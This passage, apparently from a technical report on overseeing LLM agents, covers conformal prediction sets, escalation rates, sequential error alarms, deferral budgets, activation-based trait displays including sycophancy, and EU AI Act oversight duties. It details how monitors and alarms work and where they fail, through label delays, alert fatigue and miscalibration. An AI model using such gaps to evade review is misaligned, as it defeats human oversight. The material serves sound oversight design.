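Reviewers' workload depends on how often the system escalates, which a target miss rate doesn't control. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, distinguishes the chance that at least one prediction set in a run leaves out the right answer from the chance that at least one step triggers an escalation, for example because its set doesn't contain exactly one answer. Conformal methods limit the first, so a company that sets a 10% target miss rate could still have reviewers seeing more or fewer than 10% of cases.

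If every set lists all eight answers, no session contains a miss, but the system always escalates. If every set contains only the model's top answer, the system never escalates, and 99.8% of sessions in the running example would contain at least one miss.

Allowing fewer misses usually means escalating more cases, because the sets have to grow. Li describes a three-step security agent whose designers want at most a 10% chance of a miss anywhere in the run. Dividing that 10% equally allows 3.3% per step, which makes the sets larger and sends more cases to analysts who already get more alerts than they can handle.

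Li's experiments also show how far both quantities can be from the model's error rate. Li calibrated classifiers on one network traffic dataset and ran them on another. In all 12 tests, every prediction set missed the right answer, although the classifier's top answer was right as much as 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets were empty. A rule that escalates every empty set would have sent almost everything to a human, including the many cases where the top answer was right. But so many empty sets would have shown immediately, without labels, that the calibration no longer applied.

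Reviewers also need to know how escalations are spread across sessions. If the system escalates 10% of turns in 100 sessions of 20 turns each, reviewers have 200 turns to check. These could be two turns in every session or all 20 turns in ten sessions. In the second case, it makes more sense for a human to take over those ten sessions.

### What each signal calls for

The reviewer should respond differently to a large prediction set than to an alarm from a sequential test, because the set concerns one turn and the alarm concerns a stretch of the session.

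| Signal | Likely meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Set with several answers | The model is unsure at this turn | Choose from the shortlist and let the session continue |
| Empty set | The case looks unlike the calibration data | Review the turn fully and check whether the calibration still applies |
| Error-rate alarm | The model has been wrong more often than the user permits | Hold irreversible actions and find the first wrong turn |
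| Calibration alarm | Stated confidence no longer matches accuracy | Stop using confidence to decide what to review, and check turns at random |

After an error-rate alarm, correcting only the latest answer may achieve little, because the earlier errors are still in the model's context and models tend to build on them. In Serval's experiment, for example, a model kept counting from a false number. The reviewer has to go back to the first mistake, correct it and redo the work that depends on it. This takes longer than choosing from a shortlist, so a team that expects many such alarms needs more reviewers.

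A calibration alarm may not require any change to the agent's work, since the model could be more accurate than its stated confidence implies. But if the system uses that confidence to decide which turns a human sees, the alarm is also a reason to doubt earlier turns that nobody reviewed. Checking a random sample of those turns is the quickest way to find out whether they contain confident errors.

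### Deferring within a budget

A system can decide at each step whether to act or defer to a human, rather than wait for an alarm, with a limit on how often it may act wrongly. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this to three-model debates like those in *From Debate to Decision*. After each round, the system finds the past debates most similar to the current one and calculates how often the models' answer was right. It then subtracts one margin for chance and another for the differences between those debates and the current one. The system acts once the result is high enough, and a human decides if that never happens.

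On MMLU-Pro, the system acted on 71% of questions, and 94% of those answers were right. It acted wrongly on 4.4% of all questions, far below its budget of 38%. But the models' answers after the last round were wrong 16% of the time, so a system that acted on all of them would also have met the budget. The same is true of the other three main datasets, where the budgets ranged from 22% to 33%.

The margin for chance makes smaller budgets difficult. The system compares each debate with at most 512 past ones, so the margin is at least 7.6 percentage points. Even if the models were right in all 512, their accuracy after subtracting the margin could not exceed 92.4%. With a budget of 10%, the system would require 95%, so it would never act. Wang and colleagues got it to work with a 15% budget on one dataset, where it acted on 75% of questions and was right on 99% of those.

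Simple confidence thresholds did about as well as the more elaborate method once Wang and colleagues tuned them to act on the same share of questions. Accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The more elaborate method mainly helps a user who wants to derive the threshold from a budget set in advance. It also needs assumptions about how similar debates behave, which the data can't confirm.

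Like ToolChain-CRC's target, a limit on wrong actions as a share of *all* cases can be met even when the error rate is high among the cases that the system handles alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) limits the error rate among the answers that the system accepts, which is the rate that matters to someone relying on those answers. For each candidate threshold, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on this error rate from labelled past answers. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the limit is unattainable.

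With a 10% limit, 95% confidence and 20 candidate thresholds, a threshold needs at least 57 accepted past answers to qualify, even if all of them were right. This number follows from the paper's theorem, which divides the 5% chance of failure among the thresholds. The printed algorithm leaves out that division, so a user should follow the theorem. The guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with past ones, so in the running example it would hold at most until turn 10.

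*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) tested handing over individual steps of an agent's work. A small language model worked on 100 tasks of about four steps each, involving calendars, email and files. A gate estimated the chance that the model's next action was wrong and passed 30% of the steps to a larger model.

| Method | Steps by the larger model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 48% |
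| Whole tasks handed over | 30% | 57% |
| Random steps handed over | 30% | 60% |
| Steps chosen by the gate | 30% | 69% |
| Larger model only | 100% | 82% |

Handing over steps at random produced a gain of 12 percentage points, compared with 21 for the gate. The 9-point difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 18.8. The gate's advantage over handing over whole tasks is clearer. In a separate single-step test, a stronger small model did no better with a learned gate than with random handovers, because the larger model was hardly better than the small one.

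Unlike a larger model, human reviewers take time to respond and get tired, so an overseer should compare an uncertainty signal with random escalation at the same workload before adopting it. If the signal does no better, random checks are preferable because they also provide unbiased labels.

### Whether people use the signal well

Even a good signal helps only if the reviewer pays attention to it and interprets it correctly. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this with 246 people who chatted with Llama-3.1-8B. Scores for six traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), were calculated from the model's internal activity. One group saw no scores, a second saw the scores from before the conversation, and a third saw scores updated after every message.

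After ten minutes, participants rated the model on each trait. The groups with a display gave ratings closer to the average scores, by about a third of a standard deviation, and ratings were closer with the changing display than with the fixed one by a similar amount. People without a display became more confident that they could predict the model, although in an earlier session their ratings hadn't become more accurate after a conversation. The groups with a display did not become more confident.

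These are modest gains on a task that favours the display, because the scores it showed were also the standard for judging the ratings. One participant ignored the display and gave the model the highest rating for empathy after reading replies that seemed kind. The study counted this as a large error because the scores had been negative throughout. But the participant may not have been wrong, since the scores may measure something other than what a reader would call empathy.

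The study also didn't ask people to decide when to step in. After every message, the display highlighted the trait that had changed most, however small the change. It therefore had no threshold and no false alarm rate. A reviewer who sees a highlight at every turn may soon stop looking.

Karny and colleagues cite earlier research which found that explanations increased people's trust in AI even when the explanations didn't reflect how the system had reached its answer. It also found that when people could read a model's reasoning, their trust depended more on whether they agreed with its conclusion than on how good the reasoning was. A reviewer might similarly dismiss an alarm when the agent's latest answer looks right. This is another reason to test reviewers with planted errors, including some that look plausible.

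### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use (*Article 14 human oversight*). The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to do five things: understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must ensure they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

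Article 14 sets no false alarm rate, detection rate or maximum wait. *SARC* argues that oversight can be effective only if a reviewer is available when an escalation arrives, which would make the waiting time part of compliance. This is a reasonable reading, but the law doesn't state it explicitly.

The duties also don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed them from 2 August 2026. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

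Technical standards could supply the missing numbers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish these standards. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. The standards had not been published as of July 2026, so none specified a statistical guarantee. Until one does, a buyer has to put the numbers in the contract.

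### A specification for buyers

The table sets out what a buyer could demand, with figures for the running example.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of the guarantee | Whole sessions, not single turns |
| Horizon | 20 turns; longer sessions need a new threshold |
| Label source and delay | Automated tests label every turn before the next one begins |
| False alarm rate | An alarm in at most 5% of sessions in which the error rate stays at 10% |
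| Detection rate for a named drift | An alarm by turn 20 in at least 60% of sessions in which the error rate jumps from 10% to 40% at turn 11 |
| Default when labels stop | After two turns without a label, hold irreversible actions and call a reviewer |

CUSUM with a threshold of 40 roughly meets these figures, with a false alarm rate of about 5% and a detection rate of 64%. The detection rate falls to 37% if the labels arrive five turns late, so a supplier's quoted rate of 64% means very little unless the supplier also states the label delay.

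The default for missing labels matters because a sequential test's evidence does not change when no labels arrive. A session in which the labelling system has crashed therefore looks the same as one in which nothing has gone wrong.

The buyer should also test the figures. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 fault-free sessions, and more if any of them triggers an alarm. Confirming a detection rate of at least 60% takes about 400 sessions with the named drift if the true rate is 64%. The buyer can simulate these sessions if the alarm uses only labels. Testing an alarm that reads the agent's text or behaviour requires real failures, because simulated ones may be easier to spot.

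The share of true alarms and the waiting time depend on the buyer's sessions and staff. Under this specification, about 76% of alarms would be true if one session in five contains the named drift, but only about 21% would be true if one in 50 does.

For each session, the supplier should record the model version, the calibration data, the threshold and the promised rates. The buyer should add when each alarm went off, when a reviewer responded, what the reviewer did and how the session ended. The record should also include sessions without an alarm and the probability that someone would check each one. Without this information, the buyer can count the false alarms but can't estimate how many failures the alarm missed.
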